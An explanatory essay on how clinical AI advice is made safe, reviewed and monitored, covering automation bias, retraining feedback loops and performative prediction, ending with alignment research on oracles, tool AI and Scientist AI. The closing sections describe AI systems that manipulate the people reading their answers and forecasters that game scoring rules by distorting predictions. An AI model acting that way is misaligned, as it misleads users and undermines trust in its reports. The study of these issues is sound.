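Festor and colleagues call the approach "necessary but not sufficient", and their safety case leaves a lot unproved. They counted hazardous recommendations in the data used for training, so the reduction may not carry over to new patients. They also did not assess whether patients did better after decisions defined as safe. Their off-policy estimates were 99.5 for the original system, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for clinicians. On the original scale, these would mean that almost everyone survived under the original AI and only half did under the clinicians, which is not believable. Other hazards remain, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure. The team did not test the system on a ward.

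### Limits on what a system can recommend

Software can also apply a hard limit after the model has chosen a dose. A rule that blocked the maximum vasopressor dose for everyone with high blood pressure would reduce that hazard in the table to zero, if the blood pressure reading was correct. But it would also block the dose for some patients with bleeding around the brain, whose doctors may raise their blood pressure on purpose.

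A limit on how fast a dose can change protects patients from sudden errors, such as one caused by a faulty reading. But if the software can raise a vasopressor by no more than 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute each hour, going from 0.1 to 0.4 would take six hours, and a patient in septic shock may not survive that long.

The system can also abstain when it has too little data. If the AI Clinician abstained wherever 5 percent of patients or fewer had received the recommended action, it would give no advice in nearly a third of its states. These may be the cases where doctors most want help. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), five clinicians were more open to AI advice on complex decisions, such as choosing a vasopressor, than on routine ones, though five people are too few to show much. Doctors may also take silence as reassurance.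 *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes such omission errors, in which people fail to act because the software did not prompt them.

Abstaining can lead to deaths as well as prevent them. In the infection example, if the system abstained for all mild cases and doctors treated them as before, mortality would be 27 percent instead of 25 percent, and half the benefit would be lost. Any such limit on the system's advice creates a new policy, which needs its own evaluation.

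### Two instructions over Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, known as TCAS or ACAS, that detects signals from nearby aircraft and produces two kinds of message. The first, a traffic advisory, is like a prediction. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) defines it as an indication that another aircraft is a potential threat. The second, a resolution advisory, recommends a manoeuvre, such as a climb or descent. Pilots must follow it unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, so it is closer to an order than a recommendation.

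Pilots did not always have such a clear rule. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet were flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) describes what happened. An air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict too late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Boeing's pilot obeyed. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend and kept descending, although the copilot questioned this twice. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

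MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. TCAS had coordinated its instructions to the two crews, so it was dangerous for only one crew to comply. The investigators found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and FlightGlobal reported that countries had given their pilots different advice.

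In October 2002, the investigators recommended that pilots follow resolution advisories regardless of what a controller says. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, gave resolution advisories precedence in November 2003, according to MiGFlug. In May 2004, the investigators were still asking ICAO for uniform and unambiguous rules, including a ban on manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The investigators also asked for equipment that would send advisories to controllers automatically, because the Zurich controller had missed the Boeing crew's radio report.

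Hospitals that install dosing software also need a rule for conflicting instructions, but they have much less reason to give the software precedence. Collision avoidance deals with one narrow hazard, pilots have only seconds to act, and a climb has a predictable effect on an aircraft's altitude. The effect of a slightly higher vasopressor dose on a particular patient is much less certain. Hospitals therefore usually let the doctor decide, which protects patients only if the doctor can recognize bad advice.

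### How often doctors catch bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, meant to build trust, and then wrong ones for 12 of the remaining 40 images, so these figures may not apply to a real product.

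Training does not fully protect people from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after completing a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis. Half could consult sound advice from ChatGPT-4o, and the others could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9 percent with the sound advice and 73.3 percent with the flawed advice, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors affected scores only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a study of 223 health professionals in which bad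 advice was worse than no advice.

Intensive care doctors did better when the advice was extreme. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors each treated six simulated sepsis patients in a room with a mannequin, monitors and a nurse played by a researcher. They chose doses, saw an AI recommendation and said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 percent counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion, and 29 percent of the safe ones.

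These conditions were favorable. The doctors had no time pressure, had already chosen their own doses and knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively. The unsafe doses were extreme enough that most clinicians would reject them, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the success rate. The doctors still failed to stop about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. The nurse then tried to persuade each doctor to change their decision about one unsafe recommendation, and two junior doctors who had stopped it did so. In ordinary practice, review can be much weaker. In the Kenyan clinics, when the language model made a harmful recommendation, it appeared in the final notes for more than half of the visits.

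Doctors can also cause harm by rejecting safe advice. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, and doctors stop advice at the same rates as in the simulation. They would stop about 17 unsafe recommendations and 284 safe ones. If the safe advice was better than the doctors' own plans, those 284 patients would lose some of the benefit. The rates would probably differ in practice, since a third of the advice in the simulation was unsafe, and people may check less carefully when errors are rare.

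Explanations did not clearly help. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analyzed eye movements from 19 of the doctors. Unsafe advice drew more attention to the AI screen than safe advice did (an average of 962 fixations against 704), but almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The sample was too small to rule out a difference in attention to the explanations. The doctors also did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice.

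### A judge with and without a recommendation

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether advice improved a judge's decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment used people's ages and criminal histories to predict whether they would miss court or commit a new crime. A formula turned the scores into a recommendation to require cash bail or release the person without a deposit. For each of 1,891 cases, the researchers randomized whether the judge saw the recommendation.

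The judge can make two mistakes: releasing someone who then commits a crime, or requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Court records can show when a released person is arrested again, but not what someone given cash bail would have done otherwise. Randomizing which cases come with advice lets researchers estimate how much the advice changes the number of each mistake, even though the total remains unknown. The two groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so if the judge releases ten more of these people per 1,000 cases with the advice, ten fewer must have faced needless cash bail.

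The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change when the judge saw the tool's recommendations. The judge agreed with the tool in 70 percent of cases without seeing its recommendations and in 75.5 percent after seeing them. The share of people given cash bail rose only from 25.2 to 25.6 percent. The judge's overrides were not reliably correct, but following the tool automatically would have been worse because it would have imposed more needless cash bail. The judge was therefore a useful check on the tool, but did about as well without it.

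These results come from interim data for one county. The analysis also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have been arrested again if released, whether or not bail would prevent the crime. But Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, similarly concludes from a review of research that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### What a reviewer needs

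A radiologist who doubts an AI's finding can look at the image again. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) studied explanations of chest X-rays that readers can check against the image. But a doctor cannot check dosing advice the same way, because a patient's chart does not show what would have happened on another dose. This is worrying because people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

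Reviewers are most useful when they have information that the system lacks. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* (2021) gives the example of fluid loss that electronic records do not capture. The missing information could lead software to recommend more fluid for a patient who the doctor can see already has too much. To spot such errors, the doctor needs to see which facts the system used and needs time to examine the patient. It would also help to know how many similar patients received the recommended dose and whether it was near a safety limit.

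Doctors should also write down their own plan before they see the advice, so that a large disagreement is obvious. They need the authority to refuse the advice and someone to consult when unsure. In the simulation, junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70 percent of the time and senior doctors 28 percent. A system that improves on doctors' decisions must sometimes disagree with them, so a disagreement does not show who is wrong.

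All of this can help a doctor catch an obvious overdose or a missing fact, but it helps much less when the recommended dose is only slightly wrong. If a system's doses were slightly too high for every patient and raised mortality from 25 to 26 percent, each dose could look reasonable to the doctor who approved it. Ten more patients in every 1,000 would die, and the hospital could discover this only by comparing groups of patients.

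## Monitoring a system whose advice changes its own data

Comparing groups of patients is harder once a hospital has installed a system everywhere, because nobody is treated without it. The system's advice also changes the hospital's records, because it alters what doctors do and therefore what happens to patients. The hospital later uses those records to judge the system and retrain it.

Suppose a model identifies 1,000 patients a year at high risk of dying of sepsis. Before the hospital used the model, 400 of every 1,000 such patients died, so it predicts a 40 percent risk, which is above its alert threshold of 30 percent. Doctors respond to the alerts by treating these patients early, and only 150 die.

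The developer then retrains the model on the latest year's records, in which 15 percent of these patients died. The new version predicts a risk of 15 percent, which is correct for patients who get early treatment but too low to trigger an alert. Without alerts, doctors go back to treating these patients later.

| Year | Predicted risk | Alerts | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | – | No | 400 |
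| 1 | 40% | Yes | 150 |
| 2 | 15% | No | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 150 |

If the developer retrains the model every year, deaths average 275 a year, compared with 150 without retraining. Training on all past records instead of only the latest year's is slightly worse. The pooled death rate after year 1 is 27.5 percent, below the 30 percent threshold, so the alerts still stop. After that, the pooled rate moves above and below the threshold, switching the alerts on and off, and deaths average about 300 a year.

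*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley and colleagues, 2020) showed that a score can end up oscillating between two values under naive updating, where a new model replaces the old one without accounting for the treatment the old one prompted.

### A stable model may not be a good one

The general theory comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a higher interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. Write θ for a model's parameters, Z for a case with its outcome, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the penalty for the model's error on that case. D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on the model. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data it helps to produce:

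PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged:

θₛ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₛ)

A model is stable if no other model would fit the same data better. Finding the optimal model also requires accounting for the different data that each model would produce.

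Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. To add numbers to their example, suppose the chance of heads is 70 percent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. A forecaster who starts at 70 percent and keeps retraining will move to 74, then 74.8, and settle at 75, where the forecast matches the chance of heads. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83 percent. The coin then lands heads only 77 percent of the time, so the forecast is too high, yet its error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable.

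Neither concept measures whether anyone is better off. At the radiotherapy centre, the retrained model's forecast of 30 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours is both stable and optimal under squared error, because it leads the centre to withhold treatment and so comes true. A forecast above 55 percent would lead the centre to treat these patients and raise their survival to 50 percent, but its error would be larger. Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy alone could therefore favour the forecast under which more patients die.

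*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that cannot be shown to be suboptimal using the data it induces. The radiotherapy centre could therefore check its forecasts for years and find nothing wrong. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the original framework compares models only with one another, not with having no model, so it cannot define the effect of deploying one.

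Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. The sepsis alerts violate the second condition. Lowering a prediction from 31 to 29 percent switches off the alert and raises the death rate from 15 to 40 percent. No prediction is stable, because any prediction of 30 percent or more leads to a death rate of 15 percent and any lower prediction leads to 40 percent.

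### Models undone by success and models that confirm their own errors

In 2019 Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned that prognostic models would become victims of their own success, because interventions that prevent the predicted outcome make the prediction look wrong. They proposed modelling the interventions along with the outcome. In *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* (2019), Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues agreed about the problem but thought this remedy was insufficient. As with QRISK3, the doctor needs to know the patient's risk without the intervention, and estimating that requires causal methods.

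In the sepsis example, the risk without early treatment stays at 40 percent from year to year, so a model that predicted it correctly would keep issuing alerts. But if doctors treat all 1,000 patients early, the new data lack overlap: they include no patients who went without early treatment. The developer then has to estimate that risk from older records or outside studies.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, contrast this loop with the self-fulfilling kind. In their hypothetical example of the latter, a model helps decide who receives ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model estimates that a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a 9 percent chance of survival. The hospital's cut-off is 10 percent, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After retraining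 on such cases, the model predicts a survival chance of zero, and improvements in ECMO that might have saved these patients go unnoticed.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a self-fulfilling loop using 31,269 intensive care records. When their model wrongly predicted death, they assumed that doctors switched the patient to palliative care and the patient died, which turned the false alarm into a correct prediction. The false-positive rate started at 20 percent and kept rising with each update, while the AUC stayed about the same. A model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did better than one updated every year on these altered outcomes, but much worse than one updated every year on the unaltered outcomes.

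Their assumption that doctors believe every false alarm is extreme, and the damage was much smaller when the simulated doctors were sceptical. In a later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues looked for ways to slow the decline. Choosing the threshold that maximized a common accuracy score gave a false-positive rate of 19 percent. A threshold with a false-positive rate of 9 percent was slightly less accurate at first but generally led to a better model in later years. They also point out that a silent trial cannot reveal the problem, because predictions that doctors do not see do not corrupt any outcomes.

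### How fast retraining does damage

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, ran simulations with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. They varied the share of correct warnings that led doctors to prevent the outcome. At the lowest share, one in twenty, a single retraining cut a mortality model's AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90 percent of deaths, the share of survivors falsely flagged rose from 56 to 73 percent (specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27). In the version published in 2023, one retraining reduced specificity by 9 to 39 percent across the settings, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

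The simulation also assumed that 1 percent of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died because staff neglected them. These deaths among apparently low-risk patients may explain part of the decline, although Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect.

One model can also distort another's data. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that uses one model to prevent kidney injury and later develops another to predict death. Kidney injury had preceded 404 of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data. If half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of those patients would instead appear in the records as dangerously ill people who survived, for reasons missing from the second model's data. With both models running at once, acting on one prediction could change the patient's condition and make the other out of date. When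 doctors acted on three-quarters of the correct predictions, 5,841 of the 23,053 kidney predictions and 6,962 of the mortality predictions became invalid in this way. Vaid and colleagues recommend reissuing all of a patient's predictions after any change in treatment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of performative prediction, cites theoretical work on several models that affect the same data.

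A study of a working system suggests that retraining does slower damage. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch since 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed up 100 consecutive alerts by surveying clinicians and reviewing patients' charts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts. In the simulation closest to what the researchers observed, alerts averted about a tenth of the outcomes they correctly predicted, and each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2 percent, though the changes added up over time.

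This is the better guide to a hospital's first year or two, because the researchers based the effect of the alerts on what clinicians did. But surveys and charts cannot show who would have deteriorated without an alert. The effect also depends on how well the advice works, so a hospital whose alerts save more patients should expect its data to degrade faster.

### Where the police look for crime

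Feedback can distort records even if only the people collecting the data change their behaviour. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled software that sends patrols to the areas where police have recorded the most crime. In their model, an officer on patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11 percent chance in the other. If the system learns only from what patrols find, it will eventually send them all to the second area.

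In a simplified example, police divide each round of patrols between two areas in proportion to the crimes recorded in the previous round. If they start with an even split, they record 11 crimes in the second area for every 10 in the first, so the second area gets 52 percent of the next patrols. With more patrols and a slightly higher crime rate, it then accounts for 55 percent of the records. After 25 rounds it gets 92 percent of the patrols, although its crime rate is still only a tenth higher.

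The researchers found the same pattern with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7 percent of patrols but ended up with all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

The researchers propose discarding records in proportion to how often the police visit. If 90 percent of patrols go to one area, the system ignores 90 percent of the crimes they discover there. This has the same effect as inverse propensity weighting, and in the simulations it brought the patrols back to about the right proportions. It works only while both areas still get some patrols. The researchers also assumed that police discoveries and residents' reports both reflect the true crime rate, which they acknowledge is doubtful. In medicine, correcting for who got attention is not enough,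 because an alert can change both whether the patient dies and what the hospital records.

### The price of a held-out group

The most direct way to keep learning what happens without the alerts is to withhold them from some patients chosen at random. If the hospital withheld them from 100 of its 1,000 high-risk patients, about 40 of those 100 would die, compared with 135 of the other 900. The developer would know that the risk without alerts was still 40 percent and could retrain the model without switching the alerts off. But only 15 of the 100 would have died if they had all received alerts, so withholding them would be expected to cause 25 more deaths a year.

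This results in 175 deaths in total, far fewer than the average of 275 under naive retraining. Leaving the model alone is a fairer comparison, and it results in 150 deaths, at least until the patients or their treatment change. A model left alone can fail suddenly. One hospital temporarily disabled its sepsis alerts during the first wave of Covid-19 because they were behaving so differently, ACP Internist reports.

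Before anyone knows whether alerts help, withholding them at random is no harder to defend than any other trial. Once a trial has shown that they save a quarter of the patients who get them, it is very hard to justify withholding them from 100 people every year, mainly to benefit future patients. The hospital also doesn't need that many. Withholding alerts from 30 patients would give it roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect this large, with an expected seven or eight deaths that alerts would have prevented, and it could stop as soon as the answer was clear.

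When alerts have only a small effect, withholding them from some patients does little harm, but the effect is hard to detect. If alerts lowered the risk of death from 40 to 38 percent, withholding them from 100 patients would lead to only two extra expected deaths, but chance variation would hide the difference. If the advice is harmful, the held-out patients do better than the rest. If the radiotherapy centre had kept treating a random tenth of its patients with fast-growing tumours, half of that group would have survived instead of 30 percent, and the centre could have discovered its mistake.

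### Less costly comparisons

Running the retrained version silently beside the old one lets a hospital catch the worst failures without withholding any alerts. In the sepsis example, the old version would issue 1,000 alerts and the new one none, which would be reason enough to delay the update.

The hospital could also randomize alerts only for patients near the threshold. Suppose 100 patients a year have a predicted risk just above 30 percent and another 100 just below it. The hospital could issue alerts for a random half of each group. Fifty patients would lose an alert and fifty would gain one, so if alerts help both groups about equally, the expected number of deaths would stay about the same. The result would help the hospital set its threshold, but it might not apply to patients at much higher risk.

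Adam and colleagues argue that clinicians would not accept randomization, because they would lose trust in a model that gave different advice for two similar patients. But a fixed threshold already gives different advice for similar patients, since it triggers an alert at 30.1 percent and not at 29.9. The judge in Dane County also saw a tool's recommendations in only a random selection of cases. Doctors may well object to unexplained random alerts, so a hospital would have to get their agreement first.

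Hospitals can also stagger updates, introducing the new version to wards in random order. With half of the patients on each version, about 17 would die in the first month under the silent new version and 6 under the old one. The hospital could then reverse the update after about ten avoidable deaths instead of 250 over a year. Starting with fewer wards would lower the risk, but the difference in deaths would take longer to detect. Staggering only compares the versions with each other, so it would not reveal that neither does any good.

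All of these methods work better if the hospital logs each piece of advice, the version that produced it, whether a clinician saw it, and what the clinician did next. Vaid and colleagues call for such tracking and warn against "fire-and-forget" deployment. They tested two corrections that depend on this tracking, and neither fully restored performance. One marked for the model which patients had earlier predictions that were acted on, and the other dropped those patients from the training data.

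Dropping patients from the retraining data can introduce a new bias. Colacci and colleagues found that removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome might help, since the alert might have saved them. In the first year of sepsis alerts, this rule would remove the 850 survivors and keep the 150 patients who died, so the retrained model would learn that patients like these always die.

Patients whose doctors ignored an alert are not a reliable comparison group. Suppose doctors ignore 100 alerts because the patients look well, and 10 of those patients die, while 15 percent of the patients treated early die. An analyst who took 10 percent as the risk without early treatment would conclude that early treatment was killing people. Recording why doctors ignored each alert would make this mistake easier to spot, but correcting it would require the same assumptions as any other estimate from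 past records.

### What to track

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can have a good AUC after deployment and still cause harm. Retraining can make the AUC misleading in another way. We can extend the sepsis example by adding 1,000 lower-risk patients who never trigger an alert, 100 of whom die every year.

| | Before alerts | Alerts on | After retraining, alerts off |
|---|---|---|---|
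| Deaths among 2,000 patients | 500 | 250 | 500 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Predicted and actual risk in the high-risk group | 40% and 40% | 40% and 15% | 15% and 40% |
| Change in the patients' characteristics | – | None | None |

As in the heart-attack programme, the AUC falls when the alerts start saving lives, and here it recovers when they stop. If the developer's contract rewarded a high AUC, the hospital would pay the developer more when deaths returned to 500. Calibration is off by 25 points whether deaths halve or double. Software that looks for drift in the patients' characteristics would detect nothing, because the patients are the same.

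The hospital should instead start by checking whether doctors acted on the alerts. If they acted on only half of them, deaths among the high-risk patients would rise from 150 to 275 without any change in the model, and retraining it would be the wrong response. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest that when clinicians follow a model closely and it seems to become less accurate, its advice may be working. That is a reasonable guess for the sepsis alerts, but the radiotherapy centre also followed its model closely and found more deaths than predicted. To find out whether the advice is helping, a hospital needs to compare outcomes with those of similar patients who did not get the advice, using one of the designs above.

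Both the number of overrides and the reasons for them are worth monitoring. A sudden rise in overrides on one ward might mean that the software has stopped receiving a laboratory result, while an override rate close to zero might mean that nobody is checking the recommendations. The reasons doctors give can also reveal facts that the model lacks, such as a decision to move a patient to comfort care.

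The hospital should count dangerous recommendations separately, whether or not anyone followed them. Software can check every recommendation against the hazards in the safety case. This count needs no comparison group, so it avoids much of the distortion that feedback causes. The hospital would still need about 6,000 recommendations with no hazardous ones to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in 2,000, and it would have to start counting again after any update that substantially changed the advice.

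Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require developers to describe how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect a model's performance after deployment. This omission will matter more if regulators come to rely on monitoring products after they go on sale, as the US Food and Drug Administration has proposed.

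## Whether restricting a system to predictions avoids the problem

Testing and monitoring advice takes so much work that a hospital might prefer to show doctors only a prediction. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have debated a more ambitious version of this idea for over a decade, in which a system only answers questions and leaves action to people. They worry mainly about very capable systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, but several of their arguments also apply to a sepsis alert.

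### Oracles, tools and Scientist AI

Alignment researchers use the term "oracle" for a system that can only answer questions. An oracle cannot give an injection or move money, but *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that it can still affect the world through its answers, and that a sufficiently capable one might manipulate the people who read them.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that this approach treats the system as a dangerous agent locked in a box. He proposed "tool AI" instead, with Google Maps as the model. An agent calculates which action would maximize some quantity and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but displays the result, so a driver using Google Maps can reject the route. If calculating and acting are separate steps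 in the code, a programmer can leave out the step that acts.

Google Maps predicts travel times, but it also tells the driver which road to take, so it is a recommending system. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* therefore describes such tools as planning oracles. Karnofsky's proposal removes automatic action but keeps the hard-to-check claim that one action leads to a better outcome than another.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues went further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), proposing Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true without having goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) followed with a formal safety case. Developers would first convert human text into records of who said what. The model would treat "this author wrote that the drug works" as a fact,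 and "the drug works" as a hypothesis whose probability it estimates. This is meant to make the model explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training can reward the model for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after people act on its answers, a condition called consequence invariance. Separate code then withholds any answer that the model estimates is too likely to cause harm.

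The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous model:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous models at any level of training error, counted before training favours some models over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one model in a million were dangerous and training could make such models 100 times as common, the chance of training producing a dangerous model would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those answers. Both claims are plausible but rest on argument rather than measurement. The paper also sets requirements for converting the text but does not supply a finished algorithm. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero, the nonprofit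 Bengio founded to build the system, plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other AI systems.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that its argument covers only the risk of hidden goals, not misuse or one-off honest mistakes. For a hospital, honest mistakes are most of the problem, and confounded records could still mislead a model with no hidden goals.

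### The pressure to let tools act

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to agents. People want directions only as a means of reaching their destination. Requiring a person to approve every decision also slows the system down. If approval takes half the time of a financial trade, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to collect will learn more than one that must use the data it is given. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan a tool could propose might be to use the tool itself as an agent.

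The point about speed is strong for trading but weak for statins, because a few minutes of a doctor's time make no difference to a drug that works over years. But Gwern was right about the commercial pressure to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes training models to act in the outside world as a usual stage of development.

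Advice can also have the effect of action when people follow it. Gwern's example is route planners, which change traffic patterns because so many drivers follow them, and can worsen congestion in an area by sending each driver along the route that looks fastest. Gwern also expects people to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. In the Chinese trial of insulin advice, doctors adopted almost every recommended dose. At that rate, a system that only advises has nearly the same effect on patients as one that sets the dose itself.

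### When the honest forecast gets the worst score

Even a system that outputs nothing but a probability can influence events. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI forecast, p, of the chance that a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read it, and the higher the forecast, the more of them withdraw their money. The actual chance of a run, q, is then

q = 0.1 + 0.8p

A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have read it. If an event has probability 0.1 + 0.8p after people read a forecast of p, a self-consistent forecast must satisfy p = 0.1 + 0.8p, and the only solution is p = 0.5.

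Developers commonly reward forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Squared error is one such rule. But this guarantee depends on an assumption that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, that the forecaster cannot influence the event. Without it, the expected squared error is

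L(p) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second how unpredictable the event is. Here p − q = 0.2(p − 0.5) and q − 0.5 = 0.8(p − 0.5), so

L(p) = 0.04(p − 0.5)² + 0.25 − 0.64(p − 0.5)² = 0.25 − 0.6(p − 0.5)²

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
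| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The honest forecast, 50 percent, gets the worst score because moving away from it makes the forecast slightly wrong but the event much more predictable. Forecasts of 0 and 100 percent get the same score, although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second probably destroys it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. A rule that rewards accuracy penalizes these predictions when they succeed.

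The strength of the influence matters. Let s be the self-consistent forecast, and let α be the number of points by which the actual chance rises when the forecast rises by one point. The same algebra gives

L(p) = s(1 − s) + α(1 − 2s)(p − s) + (1 − 2α)(p − s)²

If s is 50 percent, the middle term is zero, and the honest forecast scores best when α is below 0.5 and worst when α is above 0.5. For any other s between 0 and 100 percent, a forecaster with any influence can improve the score by moving slightly away from the honest forecast.

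This is an instance of a general result in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023). Under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it treats some outcome as impossible. With two outcomes, squared error and an α of 0.5, the best-scoring forecast can be off by as much as 25 percentage points.

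If there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes, but the rewards become extremely uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. They prove that no proper scoring rule can get arbitrarily close to honesty when there are three or more outcomes. An earlier paper, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022), found that proper rules can reward manipulation and constructed rules that discourage it in a model where the user can carry out audits.

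### Whether trained models exploit this

These results assume a forecaster who knows how forecasts affect events and chooses the forecast with the best expected score. Ordinary training may not produce one. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a model that had to predict two random numbers, both averaging zero. The correct forecast was always zero, but if the model forecast more than 0.5 for one number, the other became easier to predict in the next round. A model could reduce its future errors by making a bad forecast now.

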